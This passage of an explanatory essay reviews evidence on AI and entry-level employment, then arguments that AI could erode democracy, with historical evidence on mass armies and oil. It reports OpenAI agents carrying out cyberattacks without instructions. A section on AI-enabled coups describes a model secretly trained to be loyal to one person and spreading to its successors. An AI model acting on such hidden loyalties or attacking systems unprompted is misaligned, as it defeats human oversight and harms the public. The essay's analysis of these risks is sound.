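The figures for new graduates are worse. Researchers call a job or degree subject "exposed" if AI can do or speed up many of the tasks involved. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment among graduates in the most exposed subjects fell by 5 percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

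### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known study of entry-level jobs uses records from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a paper first released in August 2025, follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, with jobs such as software development and customer service near the top.

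Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, at 89 instead of 110 from a starting level of 100. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent.

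The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not from young workers becoming more likely to leave or lose those jobs. Base pay in exposed jobs has hardly changed compared with other jobs. This is consistent with the 13 percent fall in graduates' earnings, because a computer science graduate who cannot get a programming job and works in a shop earns less even if programmers' pay stays the same.

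These records also suggest that the entry-level job losses Amodei predicts would not by themselves produce the unemployment he predicts. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If half of those jobs disappeared, the economy would lose less than 3 percent of all jobs, and unemployment would rise to about 7 percent even if everyone affected kept looking for work and nobody found it. This is a rough estimate, because older people hold some entry-level jobs too. But unemployment of 10 to 20 percent would probably require many experienced workers to lose their jobs, and the payroll records show no sign of that.

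### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. According to a research review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations had already started falling in 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet think interest rates fit the timing better than AI does.

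The payroll study tests this explanation and several others. The table shows how far employment growth for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | Range |
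|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in the table. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the main cause, because rates stabilised and then fell while the gap kept widening.

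Another explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Technology companies are the usual example, but leaving out technology firms or computer occupations changes the result very little. Across exposed occupations in general, young workers' employment did rise by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, peaking in mid-2020, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 left employment well below its relative level before the pandemic, which over-hiring cannot easily explain.

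Disrupted education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The pandemic interrupted the studies of many people now in their early twenties, which may have made employers less willing to hire them for graduate jobs. Those jobs are also the most exposed to AI. Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it statistically uncertain, but the adjustment may also remove some of AI's real effect, since language models are particularly strong in the written, formal knowledge that universities teach. Exposed occupations that employ few graduates have also lost young workers, so disrupted education cannot be the whole explanation.

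The ADP sample probably also exaggerates the national decline. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey result was also compatible with no gap. ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average employer. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers' summary of the update, adds that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

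The best evidence that AI is partly responsible is the pattern of losses among occupations. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its Claude models to do tasks for them or to help them do the tasks themselves. Young workers' employment fell mainly in jobs where people hand tasks over to AI. For each additional standard deviation of automation, employment growth was about 10 points lower at ages 22 to 25, and the difference shrank steadily with age and almost disappeared after 50. In jobs where AI mostly helps people, employment held steady or grew. Interest rates, education or remote work alone would not be expected to produce this pattern.

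### Denmark and the wider labour market

If AI is responsible, employers that adopted it should have cut back on young staff more than other employers did. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark by matching survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. Their survey in late 2024 covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They compared changes in pay and hours for chatbot users with those for similar people who did not use chatbots.

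Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots' average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, even for people who used them every day, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Of the users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Chatbots may have helped them qualify for better jobs, though ambitious people may be more likely both to try new tools and to change jobs.

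Young Danes had lost ground in occupations exposed to AI, as young Americans had. But employers that encouraged chatbots had not reduced their hiring of young people any more than other employers had. This is the strongest evidence that something besides AI explains much of the decline, at least up to the end of 2024. It is not conclusive, because comparing the two kinds of employer could miss AI's effect in two ways. An employer that expects AI to do junior work soon might stop hiring juniors before adopting it. Companies that use AI might also win customers from those that don't, and the companies without AI would then cut jobs.

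The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the American workforce. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, which some of the researchers wrote for Brookings, reports that in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release the mix changed only slightly faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived. The faster change had begun before ChatGPT. If AI were putting many people out of work, a growing share of the unemployed should have come from jobs exposed to AI, but that share had not grown.

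| Study | Comparison | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed jobs | June 2026 | 19 percent shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users | December 2024 | No average effect on pay or hours above 2 percent |
| Yale Budget Lab | The mix of all American occupations over time | August 2025 | Little faster than in earlier periods |

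All three results can be right. An 11 percent fall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs removes at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs, too little to show up clearly in the national mix of occupations. The fall also came through slower hiring, so it would not have reduced the pay or hours of people who already had jobs, the group the Danish survey followed.

### AI as an assistant and AI working alone

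Workplace experiments show more directly how AI affects a person's output. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. With the assistant, staff solved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

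The finding that AI helps beginners most in experiments is consistent with their doing worst in the payroll records. If each support worker solves 15 percent more problems, a company can handle the same number with 13 percent fewer people. Unless cheaper support attracts more customers or leads the company to offer more of it, the company can shrink the team, most easily by hiring fewer beginners. An experiment on people who already have jobs cannot measure such a drop in hiring.

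Most studies of this kind find that AI makes people more productive, according to the Brookings review. There are exceptions, including one in which consultants performed worse because they relied on AI for tasks beyond its abilities. Many of the studies cover programming or customer service, and the participating companies were early adopters, so the gains elsewhere may be smaller.

The Remote Labor Index tests how well AI does freelance work without human help. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects from freelancers in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, or an average of about 25 hours each. Human judges compare the AI's result with a professional's, and the score is the percentage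 of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent, or six projects. By July 2026, the date given by Import AI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 16.1 percent, or about 39 projects. The Decoder reports that the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 8.3 percent.

These scores are much lower than METR's time horizons might suggest. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, scored about 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work, since METR's tests mostly involve software, while many of the freelance projects involve design, sound or video.

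A score of 16 percent does not mean that clients could replace 16 percent of freelancers, because a client who can't tell in advance which projects AI will do well has to check all of them and still needs someone to do the rest. The index also leaves out flawed results that a freelancer could fix in an hour, even though those might reduce paid work too. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI could take over whole professions.

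Progress on office tasks also looks gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI's performance on more than 6,000 written tasks from many occupations. AI was improving steadily across most of the tasks rather than suddenly mastering a few. This should give workers more warning, though in Restrepo's model pay can still drop suddenly after slow progress.

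### Business use and layoffs

A quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share was above 60 percent in computing and publishing. Growth had slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Businesses adopted AI faster than they had predicted six months earlier, when their answers implied a share of about 22.7 percent. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so figures from before then are not directly comparable. A business counts as a user even if it relies on AI for only one task, so widespread use does not necessarily mean a large effect on jobs.

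The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is roughly one layoff for every 800 people in the labour force. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, so it misses the fall in hiring that the payroll records show. Some of the layoffs it does include may have had little to do with AI, because, as the Brookings review points out, a chief executive looks better blaming AI than admitting to having hired too many people.

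The reasons companies give for job cuts are not a reliable guide to what AI can do. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, although AI had not become less capable in between.

In June Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for any jobs it created there. Construction work connected with data centres employed 319,000 more people than the normal trend since 2022 would predict. Lichtenberg warns against comparing this figure directly with the 208,000 layoffs, because both figures are partial and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. Those jobs also do little to help graduates who wanted to work in fields such as marketing.

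The lack of AI layoffs may depend on the state of the economy. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman economist Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have usually saved layoffs caused by automation for downturns. Goldman therefore thinks the layoffs are delayed. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), sceptics argue instead that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with their output. A recession would help to show which view is right, though it would also destroy many jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

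### Whether slow adoption will protect jobs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did, because people and organisations take a long time to change. They and Rishi Bommasani made a similar case in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. On this view, a company may take years to make good use of AI that already exists, so a sudden advance in AI need not cause sudden job losses.

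The Yale researchers think the evidence so far fits this account better than the rapid change forecast in *AI 2027*. Their Brookings article describes obstacles for employers, including privacy, legal liability and poor data, which are especially serious in law, finance and medicine. AI can already outperform radiologists at some of their work, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever. In the Danish survey, chatbot use also depended heavily on the employer. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used them, compared with 93 percent at workplaces that encouraged their use and provided both training and a company chatbot.

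This explanation is most convincing for AI that can do only part of a job, because someone then has to decide which steps to hand over, check the results and rearrange everyone else's work. AI that could do a whole job would require far less of this. An employer could give it the same accounts, instructions and deadlines as a new remote employee. Clients who hire freelancers online would hardly have to reorganise, because they already send a description to a stranger and receive finished work.

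Jobs could disappear even if existing companies don't change. A new company can start with AI and a small staff, then take customers from older rivals that adapt slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people. Their sample would largely miss such start-ups because it follows a fixed set of firms and ADP's clients are mostly larger.

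Even AI that could do whole jobs would face obstacles. Many jobs require a body, and a hospital would need a licence to use an AI doctor and someone to take responsibility for its mistakes. Licensing and liability could delay job losses in medicine and law for many years, but they offer much less protection to people who write advertisements or answer customers' emails.

### From today's AI to AI that can do everything

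The data up to 2026 are good enough to reject the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. They also show that the place to look for early effects is the hiring of young people for jobs that customers and employers can hand over to AI. They are much less useful for predicting the effects of better AI, partly because most of them are already old. The Danish records end eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5, and the best time horizon has grown more than tenfold since then.

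Even if the data were perfectly current, low unemployment in 2026 would not show whether AI will eventually make wages collapse. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before they collapse, so an economy halfway to the collapse would have full employment and well-paid workers, as would an economy in which AI never advanced much further.

Labour's share of national income would probably give an earlier warning, since it can fall while wages are still rising. But it can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between companies, so a decline would not prove AI was the cause. A clearer sign would be falling pay and employment among experienced workers in exposed jobs while the economy was growing and AI could do whole projects in their field. In mid-2026, employment in those jobs was still growing for people aged 35 to 49.

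## The argument that democracy depends on people being needed

If wages collapsed, voters could insist on a share of the income from the machines as long as they could still choose the government. Harari and several later writers doubt that people would keep that power, because they think rulers granted it only when they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

Harari made this case in *Homo Deus* (English edition 2016) and in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), where he wrote that a "useless class" might emerge by 2050. He also argues that AI may make central control more efficient than the dispersed decisions of a free society, and that people may let machines choose for them until elections lose their purpose. Any of these three arguments could be right even if the others were wrong.

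### Central planning with better computers

Harari describes democracy and dictatorship as rival ways of processing information. A democracy spreads decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship sends information to one place. In the twentieth century no central office could process all that information fast enough, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. AI can handle far more information, and it learns more from one complete database on a billion people than from partial records on a million. A government that made everyone hand over their DNA and medical records would therefore gain a large advantage in medical research.

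The economist Friedrich Hayek answered an older version of this argument, about human planners, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. Nobody collects such facts centrally, and many would be out of date by the time they reached the capital. Prices let people act on them anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why.

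Hayek's planners lacked facts more than the ability to calculate, so faster computers alone do not answer his argument. Phones, sensors and AI agents could collect many of the missing facts, but people who fear their government may still give it false information, as some Chinese commanders did during the First Opium War. AI would also help the people on the spot. A shipping company with its own AI might fill its half-empty ships before a ministry noticed them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use Hayek's argument in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, where they expect control by a few AI systems to have the same faults as central planning.

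A country can also pool its data without becoming a dictatorship. American companies trained leading AI models on enormous amounts of text, and a parliament could vote to pool medical records for research. Even if dictatorships did become more efficient, that would not explain why an existing democracy would collapse. The argument also has to assume that dictatorships would conquer democracies, or outcompete them so badly that democracies copied their methods.

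### Letting machines choose

Harari's argument about authority starts with people relying on search engines for facts and on their phones for directions. They may later ask AI what to study or whom to marry, and if its choices turn out better than their own, they will get less and less practice at deciding. In *Homo Deus*, Harari suggests that an algorithm could eventually represent a person's political opinions better than the person can, which would make voting seem pointless.

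Elections measure opinion, but they also let people dismiss their rulers, which gives rulers a reason to care what voters want. A perfect prediction of everyone's vote would not help voters if the government could ignore it. How much people lose by trusting AI depends largely on who controls it. Someone who takes advice from a system they can replace gives up little more than a patient who follows a doctor's advice.

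Manipulation is a more serious danger. Harari warns that if somebody could steer people's feelings reliably and cheaply, democratic politics would become "an emotional puppet show". Elections could continue, with votes counted honestly, and still fail to restrain the people doing the steering.

Politicians might hand over decisions too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) imagine politicians asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Officials would still sign the decisions, but they might not be able to judge the advice without asking another AI.

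### Why elites give people the vote

The argument about bargaining power would apply even if AI were bad at planning economies and persuading voters. Acemoglu and James Robinson formalized it in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority that can sometimes threaten a revolution. The elite could promise the majority money, but everyone knows it would have no reason to keep paying once the threat had passed. Giving people the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then keep taxing the rich.

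Suppose an economy produces 100 a year for ten years, of which the elite gets 60 and the majority 40. The majority is organised enough to revolt in the first year and does not expect another chance. A revolution would do a lot of damage but leave the majority with everything that remained, 60 a year or 600 in total. If the elite gave away its whole income in the first year, the majority would get 100 that year and 40 in each of the next nine, or 460 in total, so it would still revolt. A promise of 65 every year would be worth 650, but nobody would believe it. With the vote, the majority can set taxes that bring it 65 a year, so it does not revolt, and the elite keeps 350.

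The elite could also use force. Suppose a crackdown always succeeds but costs the elite 300, with 200 lost to strikes and reduced production and 100 spent on soldiers. The elite would then have 300 left, less than it keeps under democracy, so it grants the vote.

Machines could replace the workers, the soldiers or both. Replacing the workers would make strikes harmless and move most of their income to the elite, leaving the majority 10 a year. Replacing the soldiers would cut the cost of the army from 100 to 10.

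| | Elite keeps under democracy | Elite keeps after a crackdown | Elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People work and fight | 350 | 300 | Democracy |
| Machines fight | 350 | 390 | Crackdown |
| Machines work | 350 | 800 | Crackdown |
| Machines do both | 350 | 890 | Crackdown |

The numbers are invented, and the second row would change if strikes cost 250 instead of 200. Automated production makes a much larger difference in this example, because it removes the cost of strikes and gives the elite more income to protect. The majority would have more reason to revolt, since it would receive 100 instead of 400 over ten years without a revolution, but it would no longer be able to.

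Machines would probably also make the economy much larger. If output rose tenfold, to 1,000 a year, the elite could pay the majority 65 a year with only 6.5 percent of output. Even a slightly generous elite might do so, so losing political power would not necessarily make people poor. But the problem with promises would remain, because the elite could stop paying whenever it liked.

In most rich countries people already have the vote, so an elite would have to take it away. If the elite lost everything when an attempt failed, an attempt would be worth making in the last row of the table whenever its chance of success was above 39 percent (350 ÷ 890). In the first row it would never be worth making, because even success would leave the elite with less than it has under democracy. In this model, courts, constitutions and armies that refuse illegal orders help protect democracy by making an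 attempt more likely to fail. The model treats the elite as a single group that cares only about money, but real elites have internal rivalries, and many of their members would rather live in a democracy.

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas to automation. They argue that industry made elites less afraid of voters, because a car factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate and a manufacturer can threaten to build the next factory elsewhere. Manufacturers also profit from educated workers, so they have less reason to resent paying for schools.

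Garfinkel expects full automation to reverse this. People would live on either investments or welfare, so the rich would clearly not have earned their position by working, and the poor might demand much more. If voters in the example took 80 percent of output instead of 65, the elite would keep only 200 under democracy. Garfinkel would bet against democracy lasting through the next several centuries. He also warns that theories of why democracy spread are hard to confirm, and that this one leaves out culture.

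### Slow erosion

*The Intelligence Curse* compares AI with oil. A government that lives on oil money, in what political scientists call a rentier state, gains little by educating its people because it does not need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect other governments to behave the same way once most of their money comes from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards those levels as a sign that the curse had begun.

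They think AI would do more damage to democracy than oil does, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices and has to prepare for the oil running out. They also reject the common reply that people will always want some human workers. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools.

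This argument describes dictatorships better than democracies. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensions and medical care for people who will never work again, partly because those people vote. *The Intelligence Curse* allows for this. It lists votes alongside taxes and profits as reasons governments look after people, and concludes that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. So the loss of workers' taxes should not lead a democracy to abandon its citizens unless something first weakens the vote.

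Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone planning it. They argue that elections are only the most visible reason governments stay responsive, because governments also need people to pay taxes, obey laws, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the groups it recruits from may have nobody willing to defend it. As AI replaces these people, the government has less reason to listen to the public. AI surveillance could also let it stop protests before they grow, and AI-written laws could become too complicated for citizens to challenge.

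Competition would push governments to keep automating. A country that kept people in its army or tax office while its rivals automated might become weaker or poorer than its rivals. Companies would spend some of their profits from automation lobbying for more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think services might even improve for a while, with less crime and corruption, so people could lose influence over their government without feeling worse off. In the most extreme scenario, people would later be unable to secure food, land or basic freedoms.

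They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. Each of their mechanisms is plausible, but they do not measure how strong it is or how quickly it would work, so they cannot show that it would overcome deliberate resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If the process took decades, voters, wars or recessions could interrupt it at many points. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines a similar outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he treats it as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very damaging.

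### Sudden seizure

Democracy could also end quickly if a few people used AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed thousands of people to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if they refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, after special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation.

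They describe three ways this could happen. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed one person instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the loyalty might spread as the army and government adopted the model, or as the model helped build its successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems and design weapons.

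Harari wrote in 2018 that people should fear AI because it would probably always obey its masters. OpenAI agents have carried out cyberattacks without instructions, which shows that AI does not always obey. But an AI that malfunctions does not offer the protection that a soldier with a conscience does. Developers would have to build in that protection by training AI to refuse to help with a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules of this kind. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the best systems so that no small group has them alone.

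A coup could come much earlier than slow erosion, because it might need only an automated army or an unmatched ability to hack. It would also leave less time to respond. Audits and rules about whom military AI obeys would help only if governments adopted them before deploying the systems, since the winners of a coup would be unlikely to impose them afterwards. Slow erosion would also make a coup more tempting, as the example of the elite shows.

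### Using votes while they still have force

Voters in existing democracies can act while they still have bargaining power. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that democracies between 1920 and 2019 were sturdier than they looked, especially in rich countries, and that most episodes of democratic weakening did not end in collapse. But all those countries needed workers, so their record cannot show whether wealth would protect democracy in a country that didn't need them.

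*The Intelligence Curse* proposes reforms that voters could demand now. Courts and legislatures could work faster, so that a president or prime minister with AI could not act long before others could object. Tighter rules on campaign finance and corruption would make it harder for AI companies to buy influence. A constitution could also require the government to meet everyone's basic needs. That right would be harder to remove than an ordinary law, though it would still depend on the government obeying judges.

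The best time to act may not look urgent. If wages rise before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model, voters could be prosperous and satisfied just before they lose their bargaining power. Competition between countries is another obstacle, and Kulveit and colleagues regard most limits on AI as temporary unless many countries adopt them together.

Drago and Laine also want to lengthen the period in which employers and governments need people, by favouring AI tools that workers direct over agents that replace them. In 2025 they expected this period to last at least a few years. They calculated from METR's trend that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. The length of the tasks AI can complete has since grown much faster than that trend, so voters may have less time than Drago and Laine expected. However, Drago and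 Laine also thought AI would take longer to become capable of messier work.

### Owning the machines

People without jobs would have more bargaining power if they owned some of the machines. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests a public investment fund that would own part of highly automated companies and be required to pay some of the income directly to citizens. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil money, was worth more than $300,000 per person when Drago and Laine wrote.

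A fund of this kind gives people an income but may not give them power. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when the government pays everyone, people depend on the government instead of the government depending on them. Officials who controlled the payments could threaten to withhold them from opponents. Shares in citizens' own names would be safer, since a government would have to confiscate them openly. But even private owners need courts and police to enforce their rights, and they can lose influence as the economy changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting out much richer.

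A working democracy could introduce ordinary welfare payments after wages had begun to fall, but waiting to spread ownership of the machines would be riskier. Once a few people own most of the machines, they will have more to lose from any law that would dilute their share, and they can use their wealth to resist it.

### AI that works for citizens

AI could also make democracy work better. A politician could use it to learn in detail what thousands of constituents want, instead of relying on a poll with a few fixed answers. Citizens could use it to find out which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they asked for. AI auditors could examine secret government records and report only whether officials had broken the law. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests as fast as other AI systems make decisions.

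A government that controlled a system containing every voter's preferences could use it to manipulate voters. Letting an AI delegate negotiate for someone who no longer follows the discussion also comes close to the transfer of authority that Harari fears. Most of these tools can improve gradually after they are introduced, but the legal right to use them against the government must be established early. An AI auditor, for example, needs access to official records, and a government that no longer depended on its citizens would have little reason to grant it.

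### Too much government or too little

Most of these arguments concern a government or elite that becomes too strong, but Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AGI could also make governments too weak. They borrow a later idea of Acemoglu and Robinson's, that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and limit each other. On one side is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that society cannot control, and on the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Acemoglu and Robinson's examples, which include China as a despotic Leviathan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an absent one, and Britain and the United States as countries that remain in the corridor.

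AGI could make the state either too powerful or too weak. The state could use it to watch everyone and to replace the officials who now use their own judgement when they apply a rule. Companies, criminals or private citizens could use it to evade laws, or to provide services so much better than the government's that people stopped regarding the government as legitimate. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy and public offices in which people keep meaningful oversight of AI.

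The remedies for the two dangers partly conflict. Giving everyone powerful AI makes it harder for one person to seize control but gives more people the means to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Restricting AI to a few trusted organisations reduces that risk but makes a coup easier. A major attack could quickly lead to restriction, since frightened voters often accept emergency powers. Drago and Laine therefore want governments to pay for defences before powerful AI spreads, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, and AI that rewrites insecure software.

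## Historical and cross-country evidence on technology and democracy

If people lose political power once rulers stop needing them, then rulers who needed mass armies should have granted more rights than rulers who didn't, and governments funded mainly by oil should be less democratic than those funded mainly by taxes. Political scientists have studied both predictions. But no government has ever been able to do without people altogether, so this research can only test what happens when rulers need them more or less.

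### Mass armies and the vote

The great powers have needed huge armies for only part of modern history. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) examined thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew enormously in the nineteenth century, mainly because railways could move and supply them. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made large armies less useful.

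Many countries extended the vote during or soon after the major wars of this period. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, offer a theory of why. Conscripts fight well only if they have something to gain, so an elite that needs a mass army may have to make concessions to them.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested the connection in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using records going back to 1817 and only countries and years in which some men still could not vote. In these records, countries gave the vote to more social classes 47 times. The table shows the estimated chance of this happening in a given year.

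| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Conscription made a clear difference to voting rights only in wartime. At the estimated rates, a country that fought a four-year war with conscripts would have about a 40 percent chance of extending the vote, compared with 6 percent for one that fought without them.

Rulers might have extended the vote because they feared that armed men would revolt. In that case, conscription should matter most just after a war, when soldiers are free to turn on their own government, and it should lead to other democratic reforms too. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign of either. Conscription had no detectable effect on whether a dictatorship became a democracy, even after a war. Their results are more consistent with a bargain in which the government offered the vote in return for dangerous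 service. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which relies on the threat of revolution, although strikers and rioters could still have posed that threat.

Several countries fit the idea that states gave people the vote in return for military service. Germany gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, just after a war that its states had fought with conscripts. Britain introduced conscription during the First World War and removed the property requirement for male voters in 1918. In 1917, Canada needed conscripts but conscription was unpopular, and it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21.

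Other cases fit poorly with the idea that conscription leads to democracy. Britain had already extended the vote in 1867 and 1884 without conscription. German voters could elect a parliament after 1871 but could not use it to dismiss the chancellor. Napoleon conscripted tens of thousands of men a year without making France a democracy, though he struggled with draft dodging, according to *Drafting the Great Army*. Women gained the vote in most countries without having to serve, and Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and laws that gave the vote to women alone.

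The end of mass armies is a better guide to what AI might do to democracy, because it shows what happened when governments needed fewer soldiers. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result. Democracy spread to dozens of countries after 1974, just as mass armies were becoming less useful. People did not quickly lose the vote when their governments stopped needing them to fight, but those governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

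Conscripts have also done little to protect democracy from coups. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts took part in Chile's coup in 1973. French conscripts helped defeat a revolt against President Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s by disobeying their superiors, but Ingesson and colleagues consider this an exception and think officers' attitudes matter more. If so, replacing ordinary soldiers with machines would remove less protection than the warnings about AI-enabled coups suggest, while replacing officers would remove more.

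### Oil and democracy

The comparison between AI and oil in *The Intelligence Curse* depends on whether oil hinders democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross is the best-known advocate of the view that it does. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) describes how this could work. Oil gives the government a large income that it does not have to raise in taxes. The ruler uses it to keep taxes low and public spending high, so fewer people demand a say in government. The ruler also pays the armed forces well, and they suppress anyone who still objects.

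*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged the view that oil makes countries less democratic. A badly governed country can end up dependent on oil because it fails to develop anything else, so oil might not be the cause of authoritarian rule. Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. They found no general tendency for oil and other natural resources to make countries less democratic.

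*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014), a reply that used the same data, argued that most of those two centuries could not show the effect. Only four countries produced significant amounts of oil as late as 1949, and until the 1970s a few large Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. If only countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person a year are counted as oil producers, the others became democracies five times as often.

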